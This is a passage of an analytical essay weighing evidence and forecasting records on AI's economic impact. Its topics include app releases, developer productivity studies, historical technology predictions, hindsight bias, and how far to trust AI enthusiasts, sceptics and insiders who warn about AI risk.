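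The measured effect of autocomplete on releases was 10%, which fits the model well. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, more than the formula allows however much code they produce, probably because they also help with later stages. The bottleneck can therefore move as the tools improve. This explanation is more specific than slow adoption in general, and it would be wrong if reviewing became much faster and releases still didn't rise.

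### New apps without new users

Because a release may still have no users, Demirer and colleagues looked at four places where people get software. The number of new products rose most sharply in Apple's App Store, from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new extensions for Google's Chrome browser more than doubled. New apps in Google's app store for Android phones recovered only modestly from a long decline. SourceForge, an older site whose programmers seem to use AI less, showed no increase, as we would expect if AI caused the rise elsewhere.

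They then added up how much people used each month's new apps in the three months after launch. For iPhone apps they used the number of ratings instead, since Apple doesn't publish downloads. Total use did not rise in any of the stores where they could measure it. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

The researchers conclude that consumers have gained little from the extra apps, even in finding apps that suit them better. The figures are not enough to support that conclusion. Suppose monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%. The number of apps with at least ten ratings would still rise, from 8,400 to 11,200. Because users have limited time, some could have switched to an app they like better without using more apps in total.

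The study also doesn't show whether the unpopular apps are bad or whether people never find them. MacStories, which reviews apps, has noticed that many new developers now ask for coverage only after their app has gone on sale, and that their apps rarely have any reviews. Both explanations are probably partly true. Counting new apps also misses improvements to existing ones and the software that companies write for their own staff, where much of the economic benefit could be.

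### A company that doubled its output

Some of that hidden software appears in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) of 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's technology chief had told staff to use AI to double pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, so He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to the most a firm could expect than to an industry average.

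It reached the target in ten months. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that people weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to please the boss. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

AI probably did not cause the whole increase. By comparing each developer with others at the company in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that using AI increased output by 46%. The rest of the doubling came from changes that affected everyone at about the same time. These could include pressure from the target, but also benefits of AI that reached everybody, such as automatic code review, so the 46% estimate may be too low. It could also be too high, because developers chose how much to use the tools, and those with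 more to do may have used them more. Two stricter methods give an increase of only about 14% to 18%, which isn't clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

AI adoption raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Factory owners similarly gained most from electric motors in buildings without old shafts. However, the newer projects also used more modern programming languages, which may explain some of the difference.

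Colleagues could not review the extra code at the same rate. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviewers also commented on far fewer of them. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed the same, which is reassuring, but some problems in code take years to appear. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer each month, or from less than $2 to about $19 per pull request.

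If AI's effects are slow but large, it should be possible to find firms that adopted it thoroughly and produce much more than before, and this company comes close. But a pull request is an intermediate product. He and colleagues had no data on whether customers received better software, paid more for it or stayed longer, which a competitor would need to know before deciding whether to copy the company.

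## What analogies and past forecasts can prove

Four years of data haven't settled the debate, so both sides also appeal to history. Mounk compares people who doubt AI with people who once doubted the internet. deBoer answers with the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA. He writes that the smartest people in the world were sure it would change human life forever, and that the consequences were "notoriously underwhelming". Both cases are real, but someone who had heard only Mounk's would expect much more from AI than someone who had heard only deBoer's.

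### Krugman and the fax machine

In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (1998), the economist Paul Krugman forecast that the internet's growth would slow drastically, because most people "have nothing to say to each other". He wrote that it would be clear by about 2005 that the internet's effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's. People often quote this forecast to show how badly a doubter can misjudge a technology, and Snopes has confirmed that he wrote it.

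Krugman's forecast comes from a list of short predictions beside the main article. He also expected productivity to drop sharply in 1998, and Econlib (2014) quotes his later admission that he had doubted a productivity boom "and I was wrong, OK?" But another prediction on the list, which is rarely quoted, was that oil or food supplies would be squeezed within 20 years, and the prices of both soared in 2007 and 2008.

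The internet kept growing, so Krugman was wrong about that. His claim about the economy is harder to judge. In a reply to his critics 25 years later, he looked at American productivity growth over 25-year periods and found no great boom after the rise of the internet. There was only a modest increase between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. He asked whether broadband had done more for households than the washing machine, which about one in five American homes had in 1920 and almost all could use by 1970.

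Slow overall growth is only a partial defence of the forecast, because it doesn't show that the internet contributed as little as the fax machine. But slow growth does matter to anyone who cites the internet as a precedent for AI. The internet spread even though a clever person doubted it, but it is a poor example of a transformative technology in the strict sense, because growth has not changed as it did after the industrial revolution.

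### Why the past looks predictable

Krugman's doubts probably look sillier now than they did in 1998, because readers know what happened next. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied this effect in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Some students read only the passage. Others also read a final sentence stating that one of the outcomes had occurred, which was false for three of the four outcomes.

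Students who had read only the passage put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who had also read that the British won put it at 57%. A false report of a Gurkha victory raised the average estimate for that outcome from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, each with 80 to 100 students, which gave 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students rated an outcome as more probable when they had been told it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

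The students also judged the relevance of the evidence differently depending on who they believed had won. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, one set of students rated this 5.8 if they believed the British had won and 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had.

Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing what happened, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely on average. In a third, 94 students guessed how other people who did not know the outcome had answered, and overestimated the probability those people would have given it by 8.7 points.

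FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three later attempts to repeat the study. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect when it repeated Fischhoff's second experiment (a standardised difference of 0.60), but the other two found none. The effect may therefore be less reliable than its fame suggests.

Fischhoff also accepts that people can legitimately learn from an outcome. Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won might reasonably conclude that mountains favour the defender. Similarly, the internet's success is a good reason to expect more from the next communications network, but a much weaker reason to think that anyone could have predicted that success or that today's doubters are making Krugman's mistake.

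### The cases that nobody quotes

A person who says "people doubted the internet too" has picked a technology that succeeded and then looked for someone who doubted it. Almost every successful technology had some doubters.

Suppose inventors propose 1,000 technologies, of which 50 succeed, and experts doubt 40 of the 50 successes and 900 of the 950 failures. Only 40 of the 940 doubted technologies succeed, or about 4%, compared with 10 of the 60 that experts don't doubt, or about 17%. Doubt is therefore a bad sign for a technology in this example, but someone who read a book about only the 40 doubted successes could come away thinking it was a good sign.

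A fair comparison needs cases of all four kinds:

| | It happened | It didn't happen, or not in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Prominent people promised it** | Home computers and pocket phones by 2000 | Electricity too cheap to meter; a 3D printer in every home; routine genetic testing before doctors prescribe drugs by 2020 |
| **Prominent people doubted it** | Rapid growth of the internet after 1998; useful energy from the atom | House-cleaning robots by 1984; perpetual motion machines |

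Each entry is a claim rather than a technology, because people have usually made several claims about the same technology. Rutherford was wrong to dismiss atomic energy in 1933, but Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, was also wrong when he told science writers in 1954 that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In the same speech, he predicted unlimited power and a host of other advances "in about fifteen short years" (Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss*).

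The quotation was Strauss's personal view, not official policy. He said that he was speaking for himself and that a serious government body ought not to make predictions. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, concludes in *Too Cheap to Meter* that Strauss meant power from ordinary nuclear fission and expected it in the foreseeable future.

Official forecasts were also much too high. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but actual capacity that year was just under 100. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, several models from the early 1970s also greatly overestimated total American energy use in 2000. The modellers extrapolated from years of cheap oil and did not foresee the price shocks that followed.

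The genome project as a whole is harder to classify. In June 2000, President Bill Clinton said that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases" (White House, 2000). Ten years later, Francis Collins, who led the public genome project in the United States, wrote in *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010) that the consequences for clinical medicine had been "modest" and that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care.

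This supports deBoer's account of the first ten years, but Clinton had given no date. Collins had made six predictions for 2010, and he reported that all of them had come true, with some caveats. They were much less ambitious than Clinton's; one was that genetic tests would be available to predict about a dozen conditions. Collins told HealthDay's *Human Genome Turns 10* that most of the revolution still lay 10 to 20 years ahead, so that forecast can't be judged wrong until 2030.

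3D printing shows that a technology can fall short of expectations in one setting and still succeed in another. In 2013 President Barack Obama told Congress that it could revolutionise how people make almost everything, and enthusiasts expected printers to become ordinary household appliances. Few homes have one, but manufacturers routinely use 3D printing for hearing aids and some aircraft parts.

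### Old fears about coffee

Sceptics choose their examples by outcome too. In *The Doomers Were Right*, algon33 says that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI with old fears about coffee. Alexander responds to this kind of argument in *Desperately Trying to Fathom the Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), on his blog Astral Codex Ten: people once worried about coffee, which turned out to be safe, so AI will be safe too. He says this makes no more sense than arguing that AI must be a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

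Alexander points out that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol, which killed or poisoned huge numbers. A list of false alarms is useful only with evidence that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has shown this.

How someone found an example also affects what it can prove. Suppose one person believes that 10% of public alarms are justified and another believes that 90% are. An alarm picked at random from history is nine times as likely to be false if the first person is right than if the second is. But someone who looks for a false alarm will find one in either case, so the coffee story has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gives almost no reason to prefer either view.

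Alexander then admits that he once liked an argument with the same flaw. The AI researcher Stuart Russell used Rutherford's "moonshine" speech to warn against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. Alexander rephrases this as "at least one thing was possible, so superintelligent AI is possible too". The Rutherford story shows that leading experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but few people deny that, and experts have also been right, as when they called perpetual motion impossible.

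In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, some of Alexander's readers defended the coffee story as a reminder of a rule of thumb. One suggested that most threats come to nothing when the people announcing them stand to gain. Another thought the message was that experts are often wrong about new technologies. Either rule might be true, but it would have to be tested on many cases, including warnings that people acted on. One commenter noted that people remember the thinning ozone layer and the Y2K computer bug as false alarms, although governments and firms did a great deal to prevent the damage. Y2K may still have been partly a false alarm, since another reader recalled that many small businesses did nothing about it and suffered little.

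Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a more careful argument. It suggests that because so many people have expected technology to destroy civilisation, a common social pattern probably lies behind the predictions, whether or not a particular one is plausible. If so, widespread fear of AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. But the same pattern would exist if one of the fears were correct, so the danger still needs to be assessed separately.

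### When a comparison is informative

A comparison is worth more when the same cause would produce the same result in both cases. Even if coffee is safe, that is little evidence that AI is, because they have almost nothing in common that would make both safe. deBoer's comparison of AI with nuclear power is better because he names a cause. He argues that people had good reasons to expect nuclear power to become the main source of electricity, but they didn't account for the people who would object to it. He expects privacy rules, copyright laws and lawsuits to hold back AI in a similar way.

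The comparison with nuclear power is more useful for predicting what will happen to data centres, or to AI systems that hospitals have to approve, than for predicting how many people will use chatbots. A power company needs a licence and many years of construction before a reactor produces electricity, so opponents have plenty of time to stop the project. They have much less time to stop a chatbot, because it reaches users as soon as a company releases it.

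It helps to choose the reference class before looking at the results, because otherwise people can pick the examples that suit their view. An AI enthusiast can pick a class in which every technology succeeded, such as electricity and the internet, while a sceptic can pick one in which nearly all of them disappointed, such as 3D printing and the metaverse. Using a list drawn up in advance avoids this problem, as long as nobody removes the failures.

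### How technology forecasters have done

In 1967 the futurist Herman Kahn published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations he considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In 1998 Krugman found that about a third had happened, mostly in information processing. Radical new power sources and undersea cities had not arrived. Kahn correctly doubted that house-cleaning robots would be available by 1984, but wrongly considered them almost certain by 2000.

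Kahn rarely failed to mention something that did happen. Krugman couldn't think of a single important technology since 1967 that was missing from the list. Someone who used it as a guide would have been ready for home computers, and also for a great many things that never came. (Krugman was using the list to argue that people expect too much from technology, so another judge might have been more generous.)

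In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) rated forecasts made in the 1990s for about 2020 as quite accurate. By contrast, Dan Luu (2022), in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, found that most of the famous futurists he checked had poor records. The forecasters who did better tended to know a subject in detail and to learn from their mistakes. Futurists may become famous partly by making bold predictions, so their records are a poor guide to how well less famous specialists forecast.

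*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) analyzes why some forecasts are better than others. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and forecasts based on quantitative methods were more accurate than those based on opinion. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually. Expert judgment seems to be better for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods for predicting when.

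### AI forecasts before 2025

The early history of AI fits this pattern. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

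Sceptics often quote these three men, but their views were not typical of computer scientists. When the British researcher Donald Michie polled people in the field in 1972, most thought human-level machines were at least 20 years away, and many of them thought 50 years or more.

More recently, experts have made the opposite mistake. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced its AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Simon's forecast about chess was 29 years too early and the median forecast about mathematics was about 28 years too late, so it isn't safe to assume that AI forecasts always err in the same direction.

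### Eighteen months in which most people expected too little

The writer Benjamin Todd reports the 2024 survey in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He also scores 18 months of forecasts there, including his own. Some of these forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. The panel's questions and answers were on record before anyone knew the results.

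| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
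| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected more progress than most people on both of the first two tests, so the typical forecast was even further off. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting political events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

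According to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, a guess of six to 18 months would have been quite accurate.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would fall partway back to the older, slower trend. He also measured gains in test scores in percentage points instead of proportionally. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, so a forecaster who expects the same progress from 10% should predict 20% rather than 12%.

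These results are good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI in 2025 and 2026, but weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests. Nearly all the answers depended on how fast AI improved, so misjudging that speed could make several forecasts wrong at once. One period of fast progress also doesn't show that the next will be fast. Todd may have overcorrected, since he now suspects that his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 is too high.

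### deBoer's scenario and the optimists' promises

deBoer's 2025 essay includes a long note describing how language models might disappoint. Companies struggle to earn money from them, and returns from extra computing power level off. Several AI companies sell shares to the public and flop. Businesses find that people still have to check everything, customers grow tired of machine-made content, and language models end up as useful but ordinary software.

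He called this scenario plausible but admitted it was "chancy", and he gave no dates, so a strict judge can't mark any of it wrong yet. As a description of the near future, though, it has done badly on the points that are easiest to check. Revenue passed the superforecasters' estimate five months early, and progress did not level off. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was the largest in history, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, and the shares rose 17% on the first day.

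Other parts of deBoer's forecast have held up better. Surveys have found the public becoming less accepting of AI, and human review has limited how much programmers gain from it. But the company that doubled its output let many more changes through without human review, which isn't what deBoer expected. His conclusion that "no revolution ever comes" is still unsettled.

*AI 2027* appeared in the same year and is a useful comparison because it is also a detailed scenario. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd reports that events overall have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. That makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he scored, although its most dramatic events are set later.

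Optimists who give dates also miss many of them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions, five of which had been judged by August 2026. The one success was Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then.

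The Ledger's count of one success in five predictions and Todd's judgment of "slightly too optimistic" measure different things. The Ledger marks a prediction for 2025 as a failure even if it comes true in 2026, while Todd considers how late it was. The Ledger's rule is more useful for deciding whether to plan for something this year, but the size of the error matters more for deciding whose picture of the next five years to trust. Five verdicts are also too few to support a general success rate, particularly since the Ledger picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and relies on AI models to check its grades.

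In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Ledger counts this as a failed forecast because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase is a good test of his career advice but a poor test of how well software reads scans, because hospitals could need more radiologists even if the software had become excellent.

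### From test scores to social effects

Hinton's advice went wrong where he inferred what would happen to people's jobs from what a technology can do. Kahn had the same trouble. He correctly expected home computers and pocket phones, but he also thought Americans would be working 30 hours a week by 2000, with 13 weeks of holiday a year. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was also much more accurate about AI's abilities than about its social effects.

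Collins underestimated how quickly the cost of reading a genome would fall and overestimated how quickly doctors would use genetic tests. About 20 years after the first draft of the human genome, the biotechnology magazine GEN asked specialists to judge predictions he had made for each decade to 2040. He had expected the cost of reading a person's whole genome to fall below $1,000 by 2030, but Illumina claimed to have reached that price in 2014. He had also expected that by 2020 doctors would check how a patient's genes would affect their response to a drug before prescribing it. A specialist told GEN that such testing was still relatively rare, partly because doctors often didn't know what to do with the results and insurers didn't always pay.

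Laboratories can make sequencing cheaper on their own, but changing how doctors prescribe drugs requires doctors to learn something new and somebody to pay for the test. Collins could therefore infer very little about how quickly prescribing would change from knowing that sequencing would become cheap.

These examples were all chosen after the fact, so they show only that a forecaster can have one of the two skills without the other. Todd's results are better evidence, because he and the other forecasters answered both kinds of question in advance. They badly underestimated progress on tests, but most of them correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Someone who saw that the test forecasts were too cautious and raised every forecast to match would have become less accurate about the economy.

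However, being right about the economy so far gives us little reason to trust one forecaster over another. Todd expects AI to have enormous effects and deBoer doesn't, but both thought most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while.

Revenue is a more direct sign of social effects than a test score, since people have to want a product before they pay for it. But a company can double its AI spending before it knows whether its customers are better off.

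A good forecasting record on one kind of question also doesn't easily carry over to another. The superforecasters' excellent records on political questions, for example, did not help them foresee progress in AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. He says researchers still need to learn how much of that skill carries over to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

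Todd's record is a good reason to listen to him about next year's test scores, and people who said in 2025 that language models would soon stop improving should carry less weight on that subject. Neither record is much help in predicting what AI will do to employment by 2040. Someone who forecasts test scores can find out several times a year whether they were right and adjust their methods, while someone who forecasts employment in 2040 gets one result, 14 years from now.

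## How far to trust committed advocates

People choosing a career today have to decide before they can know which forecasters were right about AI's effect on employment. Most will ask somebody who knows AI well, and that person is often an enthusiast with money at stake.

The evangelism problem is that knowledge, enthusiasm and financial interest tend to come together, because each leads to the others. Someone who finds a new technology exciting spends more time with it and learns more about it. An AI company may then hire her and pay her partly in shares, which gives her a reason to want others to be excited too. When she tells a neighbour that AI will transform his job, she may be describing what she has seen, what she hopes for or what would make her richer, and she may not know which.

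People who aren't enthusiastic about a technology and own no shares in it are easier to trust, but they often know less about it. deBoer, for example, mentions that he doesn't use language models in his own work, so he is unlikely to be dazzled by them but also has fewer chances to notice when they improve.

### What a layperson can check

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He identified five kinds of evidence that don't require the layperson to become an expert:

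| Evidence | How to use it with AI | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | See whether each side answers the other's objections | The better debater may not be the better expert |
| Agreement from other experts | Find out how many researchers share the view | They may all have taken it from the same source |
| Qualifications and reputation | Look for relevant research that other specialists respect | Skill at building AI is not knowledge of labour markets |
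| Interests and biases | Find out who pays the speaker | A biased speaker can still be right |
| Track record | Compare old predictions with results | A good record on one subject may not carry over to another |

Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence. Most people can't follow the calculations behind an eclipse forecast, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. After enough correct forecasts, they have good reason to trust the astronomer about eclipses they can't check yet.

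He was more cautious about counting how many experts agree. If a guru has 100 followers who believe whatever he says, their agreement adds no evidence for his claims. AI researchers aren't slavish followers, but colleagues at one company see the same internal results and hear the same arguments, so their opinions aren't fully independent.

Nobody has a track record like the astronomer's for AI's effects on a whole society. Advocates' interests are much easier to investigate, which may be why people arguing about AI so often discuss them.

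### The certainty trough

People's confidence in a technology may not rise steadily with their knowledge of it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed people involved in guiding nuclear missiles and described the results in his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew what the tests had left out and had some doubts. Outsiders who distrusted the whole programme, or who favoured bombers instead, had many more. The people with the fewest doubts were committed to the missiles but had not produced the figures themselves. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough", because these people sit in a dip on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work.

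If the trough applies to AI, a manager who has just bought an AI system, or a consultant who teaches others to use it, may be more confident in it than the engineers who test it. An outsider would then learn more by asking an engineer what goes wrong.

But MacKenzie's curve was a rough sketch, and people who make a technology don't always have healthy doubts about it. In a 2005 study of climate modellers, the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that some were so attached to their models that other atmospheric scientists saw the models' weaknesses more clearly than they did. The leaders of AI companies have also been slightly too optimistic about their own technology.

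### Programmers who thought they were faster

Programmers who use AI in their daily work should be able to tell whether it saves them time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help to improve) for an average of five years.

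The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took them two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random whether to allow AI on that task. When they allowed it, the programmers could use any tool they liked, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude models. They logged their time on each task and usually recorded their screens.

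These are the results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the programmers | 76 |
| The programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The programmers' own time logs showed that they took 19% longer with AI, but they believed it had made them 20% faster. They had no obvious reason to lie. The result is even stranger because they were free to ignore the AI. If they could have told when it would help, they would have used it only on those tasks and could not have been slower overall.

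The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The setting was also unusual, because the programmers knew their projects extremely well and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warned that the result does not rule out AI being useful elsewhere, or later models helping in the same setting.

The evidence that the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Even if AI slowed them by only 2%, their estimate was 22 percentage points too favourable. METR (2025) wrote a month later that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

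### What METR found later

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original study. This time the ten returning programmers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones finished 4% faster. Neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI (METR, 2026). Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

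For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves four hours out of 20, or 20%. If she keeps three of those four out of the experiment, the researchers measure only the remaining seven tasks, on which AI saves one hour out of 14, or 7%.

Anyone who still cites METR's 2025 trial as proof that AI slows programmers down is relying on evidence about old tools. METR itself believes that programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, though it has only weak evidence of how much faster.

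People's estimates of their own gains have also grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more *valuable* their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Both could be true, since AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth the time before. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour that would once have taken a week, but the chart might add little to the research.

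METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two separate questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more accurate, or so wary of repeating its mistake that they guessed too low.

### Whether a useful product needs preaching

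Sceptics sometimes treat advocates' enthusiasm as a bad sign. A reader commenting on deBoer's essay argued that people adopt useful technology voluntarily. The reader wrote that nobody had to force anyone to buy an iPhone, but that employers now order their staff to use AI.

This is a good reason to distrust some adoption figures. If a company requires its staff to use an AI tool every day, their daily use doesn't show that they find it useful. What people do when they have a choice is better evidence. Many programmers turned down $50 an hour rather than do half their tasks without AI, which suggests that they value it. The reader also accepted that people were adopting AI for writing code and reading medical scans without being pushed.

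But many useful ideas have also needed committed advocates. In the 1840s, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis greatly reduced deaths in a Vienna maternity ward by making staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and many other doctors still refused to do it. Washing was extra work for doctors, and the benefit went to their patients. Even electric motors needed some advocacy before factory owners would rebuild their factories around them.

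The argument works best for something like a phone, where the buyer is also the user and can quickly tell whether it is any good. Even then, free choice doesn't prove that a product helps, since the programmers in METR's first trial repeatedly chose to use AI while it was slowing them down.

### Anger and the wish for a different life

deBoer's own argument is about why advocates get so angry. He noticed that Mounk and others seemed to resent people who were merely indifferent to language models. In his view, they are not really talking about technology. They want to escape a life of pointless meetings, student loans and commuting, and beyond that illness and death, and they hope that AI will set them free. He compares them to the many religious and political movements that have expected the world to be made new.

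If deBoer is right that someone longs for a revolution, that person's confidence is weak evidence about AI, because they would probably expect a revolution whether or not one was coming. His argument is a reason to set the confidence aside and look at the person's evidence. It can't show that the evidence is bad, because someone who badly wants something to be true may also have good reason to believe it.

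It is also easy to misjudge people's motives. deBoer suspected that Mounk was defensive because Mounk now had language models do most of his writing. Mounk strongly denied this, and deBoer added a note to the essay saying that he believed him. Anger can also have many causes. An engineer who thinks a bridge is unsafe may be furious with colleagues who ignore her, whether or not she is right about the bridge.

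Sceptics have motives too. A professional writer has an obvious reason to hope that machines will never write well. It can also be pleasant to be the sober person among excited people, and deBoer comes close to claiming that role when he says that somebody has to point out that sometimes "stuff just doesn't happen". These motives don't make him wrong, but neither he nor the advocates can dismiss the other side's arguments by explaining why that side finds them attractive.

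His complaint about conflicts of interest is more useful, because readers can often look up a person's employer and shareholdings but can't look up whether that person secretly longs for deliverance. He points out that two technology podcasters, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, regularly interview people with a financial stake in AI.

### An appeal to friends and family

In February 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company and invests in others, published the essay *Something Big Is Happening*, which tens of millions of people saw. He wrote it for friends and relatives who kept asking him about AI, and said he had been giving them a polite version because the truth sounded mad. He compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were worried about a virus while most were still planning holidays.

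Shumer's main evidence was his own job. He wrote that he was no longer needed for the technical part of his work, because he could describe an app in plain English, leave for a few hours and come back to find it built and tested. He expected the same to happen to lawyers, accountants and others, and cited AI developers who thought it would take one to five years. He urged readers to pay for the best models and spend an hour a day trying them on real work.

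Shumer's essay is a clear case of the evangelism problem. He knew far more about the newest coding tools than most of his readers, and he stood to gain if they believed him. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, objected that Shumer gave no data showing that AI could build complex apps without errors. Marcus also noted that a METR chart Shumer relied on measured software tasks that models completed only half the time.

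Shumer's results on Goldman's tests are mixed. His track record includes a 2024 announcement that his model Reflection 70B was the best open model in the world. Outside testers could not reproduce the results, and he apologised for getting ahead of himself. His qualifications made him a good witness about building apps, but he had no special knowledge of law or accounting.

His advice to try the tools is better than asking people to take his word for it, because a lawyer can see for herself whether a model can find the flaw in a contract. But the METR trial shows that trying a tool isn't enough to learn whether it saves time. She would also need to time herself on similar contracts with and without it, counting the time she spends checking its work.

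Shumer's description of programming has held up well. METR's later tests and the surge in new apps both support his claim that AI can do much more of that work than it could in 2025. His prediction for other professions is still unsettled, because its five-year window ends in February 2031.

### Warnings from the people who build AI

Some of the best-informed people in the industry are frightened of what they are building. In principle, that should make them easier to believe than people who praise it, but critics reply that the fear is also a form of advertising.

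The historian Lee Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021, mainly to describe academics and journalists who turned companies' boasts into warnings. A critic who says an app can control people's minds, for example, has accepted what the app's maker tells advertisers. The critics he described could be sincere and have nothing to sell.

By 2026, writers were using the idea against the companies themselves, as Seymour did in Jacobin. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) defines criti-hype as using exaggerated self-criticism to promote a technology's power, which adds an accusation about motive that Vinsel's argument didn't need. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, is closer to Vinsel. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists assume the people who make AI must know best. He doesn't think the insiders are lying, and suggests they have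 come to believe their own myth.

Ball and Jones were responding to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. In seven posts, Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". He also said senior people softened their language for the press and expressed more fear in private.

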